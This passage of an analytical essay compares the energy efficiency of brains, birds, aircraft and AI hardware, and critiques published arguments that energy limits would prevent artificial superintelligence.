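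Achievements make these differences look larger than they are. The first person to prove a theorem gets nearly all the credit, even if a rival was a week behind. Education and opportunity matter too, and someone who solves a mathematical problem quickly may have spent twenty years developing that ability. Small inherited differences in how neurons connect might also have large effects that can't be seen by counting neurons.

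Studying changes within one person avoids some of these problems. The record holder in one memory contest correctly recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study. Competitors usually do this by imagining a walk through a familiar place and leaving each item somewhere along the route. Zheng and Meister describe this as a way to fit an unnatural task into a brain that evolved for navigation. The competitor keeps the same neurons, though training changes some of the connections between them.

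A better method can therefore help the same neurons achieve much more, and most people never discover this one on their own. The gains are likely to be largest for tasks our ancestors never faced, such as memorising digits or proving theorems. People differ much less in how well they recognise a chair or walk across a room, and the brain's methods for those tasks may already be very good.

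## What engineered machines show about the limits of evolved designs

Even if neurons are efficient, machines may not struggle to match the brain. Engineers have already competed with evolution at flight, where performance is easier to measure.

### Birds and aircraft

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with ten aircraft. One measure was the distance each could fly per unit of energy. The other multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass, so a heavier flyer scored higher if it flew equally far on the same energy.

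| Flyer | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) | Mass × distance per energy (kilogram-metres per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (a model plane that crossed the Atlantic) | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.08–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (a solar-powered aircraft) | 1,490 | 111.7 |

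A butterfly can fly tens of millions of times as far as a 747 on the same energy, but it weighs only about half a gram. In AI Impacts' original comparison, which accounted for mass, the 747 was more efficient than the butterfly, and the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the 747. In 2022 AI Impacts added an aircraft called the Zephyr, which scored about 50 times higher than the albatross and so put a machine ahead of the animals.

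Most of the Zephyr's energy must come from sunlight that its score doesn't count. For an aircraft in steady, level flight, the second measure equals its glide ratio times the efficiency of its propulsion, divided by gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²). To earn its score without uncounted energy, the Zephyr would need a glide ratio of at least 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70. The albatross also gets energy from its surroundings, in its case from the wind. The top of the ranking therefore mostly reflects how much energy each flyer can collect from its surroundings, and AI Impacts calls the results weak evidence about the best possible designs.

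Aircraft clearly surpass birds in speed and load. A 747 uses about 480 kilojoules per metre, or 120 megawatts at a cruising speed of 250 metres a second. An albatross gliding at 15 metres a second uses about 60 watts. The aircraft uses two million times the power to carry about 40,000 times the mass 17 times as fast.

A bird couldn't match an aircraft just by growing larger. If it doubled in every dimension, its weight would rise eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed, so the bird would have to fly about 41 per cent faster to stay up. It would then need about 41 per cent more power per kilogram, which adding muscle wouldn't provide. A jet engine produces far more power per kilogram than muscle, and an aircraft doesn't have to develop in an egg or find its own fuel.

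### Why a wasteful design may be easier to build

By AI Impacts' second measure, the Wright Flyer was about a fiftieth as efficient as an albatross. The Wright brothers needed an engine with enough power, but they didn't need to match a bird's efficiency.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about artificial intelligence, uses aeroplanes as a precedent for thinking machines. He argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that a machine with the same abilities would be hard to build. If a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level intelligence, evolution would still have produced brains like ours, because an animal with a simple brain that used ten times the energy would have starved. We would therefore see the same complicated, economical brain whether or not the simple design worked.

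I think this is right about the evidence, but it only removes a reason for pessimism.

Someone still has to find a simple design that works. With flight, engineers solved the remaining problems soon after they had powerful enough engines. Intelligence might not depend so heavily on one factor, although language models, which use huge numbers of very simplified neurons, suggest that size and computing power can achieve a lot.

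### Energy per operation

The AI chipmaker NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100-megawatt site containing 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once). Dividing the GPUs' combined peak speeds by the site's power gives 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule for 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹³ for 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure assumes the chips can skip some of the arithmetic. The site's power also runs memory, networks and ordinary processors, but NVIDIA doesn't specify whether it covers cooling.

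An older chip, the H100, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). This figure is nearly as high as Rubin's, but it covers only the chip. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that GPUs use about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre, so a whole site of H100s would perform well under half as many operations per joule.

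Estimates of the brain's operations per joule are much less certain. This table shows three published estimates divided by Rubin's peak figures. A ratio above 1 means the brain does more operations than Rubin for the same energy.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per joule | Ratio to Rubin, 16-bit | Ratio to Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events, low and high counts of synapses | 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ | 2 to 22 | 0.2 to 2 |
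| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 31 to 3,100 | 2.5 to 250 |
| 10¹⁸ operations a second | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 25,000 | 2,000 |

The first row comes from Olin-Ammentorp (2025), *More than MACs*, the second from Sharma (2026), *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, and the third from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025). All three put the brain's power use at 20 to 25 watts, but their estimates of how much computing it does vary so widely that its efficiency ranges from six times worse than the machine's to 25,000 times better.

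Real workloads also run well below a chip's peak. Sharma assumes that chips achieve 10¹² operations per joule in practice and concludes that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient. This estimate rests on assumed operation counts rather than on measurements of the energy a brain and a machine use for the same task.

### Energy per task

Comparing the energy that brains and machines use on a whole task avoids having to decide how much computation a synapse does. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips used clearly less energy per word. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, raises the human figure to 30 joules per word.

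The models achieve this only by serving many people at once. A GPU has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory, which takes about the same energy for one user as for a hundred. The energy per word is roughly

m + k/b

where k is the energy for fetching, m is the energy for each user's own calculations and b is the number of users served together. If k were 100 joules and m were 1 (invented figures), one user alone would need 101 joules per word, but a hundred together would need 2 each. A brain is economical with only one user.

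The energy used by a complete request depends greatly on the task. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) cites Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt and estimates of 0.3 to 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives figures for longer jobs, including work by AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The last three columns show how long a person could work on the same energy, depending on how much of the person's energy use is counted.

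| AI request | Watt-hours | Whole body (100 W) | Whole brain (20 W) | Extra energy for mental effort (1 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt | 0.24 | 9 seconds | 43 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Standard agent request | 1.1 | 40 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 | 24 minutes | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |

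Someone who spends 20 minutes drafting a reply that a chatbot could write from one median prompt uses more energy than the chatbot, even counting only the extra energy the effort takes. But an agent that reasons at length can use more energy than a person. A ten-minute job takes a person about 17 watt-hours, counting the whole body, which is a third of what the agent uses. The agent figures cover only GPUs, and the whole data centre probably uses about two and a half times as much. If the agent fails half the time, each success takes twice the energy.

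*La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros* (Parolari, 2026) describes a study from KAIST, a South Korean university, in which some requests to AI agents used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot's answer. Agents reason repeatedly and call on other software, and GPUs stay switched on while the agents wait.

These figures exclude the energy used in training. At 100 watts, a person uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp compares this to the energy used to train a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 90 days would use as much energy as 10,000 people in their first 25 years. But if the resulting model answered a trillion requests, training would add only about 0.2 watt-hours to each.

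### The case for the brain's economy

Two reviews from 2026 argue that brains remain far more energy-efficient than AI. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. This is a poor comparison because the supercomputer isn't doing a person's work and may be doing many tasks that no person could.

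Chiel and colleagues' explanation of how brains save energy is more useful. Most neurons are silent at any moment and connect to only a small fraction of the others, while GPUs typically multiply whole tables of numbers. Chemical signals can quieten circuits that aren't needed for a task, and people can often learn from a single example. The team acknowledges that copying many of these methods would bring little benefit on current AI chips, which suit dense arithmetic.

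Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, say the brain has an advantage of orders of magnitude in learning and adapting over a lifetime. Like Jamadar and colleagues, they suggest that the brain's background activity at rest prepares it for later tasks.

The brain's advantage in energy efficiency is especially large for memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has 12,000 terabytes of fast GPU memory, which matches 20 to 200 brains, but it uses as much power as five million brains. The brain therefore stores at least 25,000 times as much per watt. Machines can use less energy by keeping information in slower memory, but then they can't calculate with it as quickly.

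These reviews make a good case that engineers could learn from the brain, but they don't show that a machine must be as efficient as the brain to be as intelligent.

### Would a superintelligence need too much power?

Jay Coggan, one of Chiel's co-authors, had already made that stronger claim. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argued that energy makes a superintelligence, a machine significantly more intelligent than people, highly unlikely with current computer designs. They calculated its power as

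E × f × G × s

where E is a brain's power (12 watts), f is how much more energy a computer needs for the same computing, G is the number of people it has to outdo together, and s is the margin.

Stiefel and Coggan took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts and run about 30,000 times slower than real time. They calculated that this power was 9 × 10⁸ times a brain's, then multiplied by 30,000 to get an f of 2.7 × 10¹³.

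The estimate uses a G of 8 billion, the world's population, and an s of 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. This gives a power requirement of 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. A machine that had to outdo only one person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

An arithmetic error makes f and both answers four times too high, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸. Stiefel and Coggan also consider that a machine might need a thousand times less energy if it reproduced what the brain does without the biological detail. With the error corrected and that saving included, the machine that outdoes one person needs about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US generating capacity. That is enormous, but it no longer rules the machine out. A preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial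 Superintelligence*, used 8 million people instead of 8 billion, which alone changes the answer a thousandfold.

A more basic problem is that the computing needed to simulate a brain doesn't measure the useful computing the brain does, as with synapses and single neurons. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they assume most of what they need to prove when they insist that it must do the same amount of computing as the brain and rule out shortcuts through clever software.

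In 2016, Sandberg answered a similar argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had estimated that a computer with the human mind's abilities would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg argued that the energy a task needs depends on the method. His example was adding a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds.

Current machines let us check f directly. A job that occupies a 12-watt brain for ten minutes takes 7,200 joules. If f were right, a computer would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ joules for the same job, as much energy as the world uses in nearly three hours. The GPUs handling an agent request with reasoning use about 180,000 joules. If one such request completes the job, f is about a trillion times too high for that job.

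Stiefel and Coggan could reply that success at writing or other limited tasks isn't human-level intelligence, and models do still fall short at some ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). But lack of power is a poor explanation for that result. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, matching even one person would take about 10,000 times that much, yet models good enough to test against an employer's staff already run on a small part of those 30 gigawatts.

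Energy could still delay a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much computing one would need. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take more than eight years, though better chips and software would reduce the power required.

### What more power can buy

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that if the brain's hardware and methods are both near their practical limits, an AI that redesigned itself would have little room to improve. He therefore rejects Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI far surpasses people within days or even hours. He adds that chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation while the brain is still more energy-efficient than their chips.

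One critic replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Eight billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of the world's energy use, so a machine could draw on far more power than they do. Another critic pointed out that brains are far from the physical limits on other measures, such as how many brain-sized intelligences someone can produce in a year. Cannell accepted that energy wouldn't tightly limit the first machines with human-level general intelligence, though he expected it to make up a growing share of their cost.

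Both sides have a point, because their claims are partly about different things. If hardware has little room for improvement, an AI can't become vastly more efficient overnight by redesigning its chips, and new power stations and data centres take years to build. This limits how fast machines can improve through hardware, but it is weak evidence about how capable they can eventually become. Cannell's conclusion also requires the brain's methods to be close to the best possible, and the efficiency of neurons doesn't show that they are.

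An animal can't escape its energy limits in the same way. A gorilla that already feeds for eight hours a day can't eat enough to fuel another brain. Human brain size is also limited at birth, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A person's knowledge can't be copied directly into another brain, whereas a company can copy a trained model exactly and run it on as many chips as it can afford.

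Sharma's middle estimate for the brain is 10¹⁶ operations a second. A machine that did 10¹² operations per joule would need 10 kilowatts to match that, or 500 times the brain's power. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost a dollar an hour. A 100-megawatt site could run 10,000 such machines. With the highest estimate in the table, 10¹⁸ operations a second, each machine would need a megawatt and $100 of electricity an hour, and the site could run only 100. The brain's advantage in energy per operation makes rival designs more expensive to run but doesn't limit what they can do, and whether any of these machines could think as well as a person would depend on their software.
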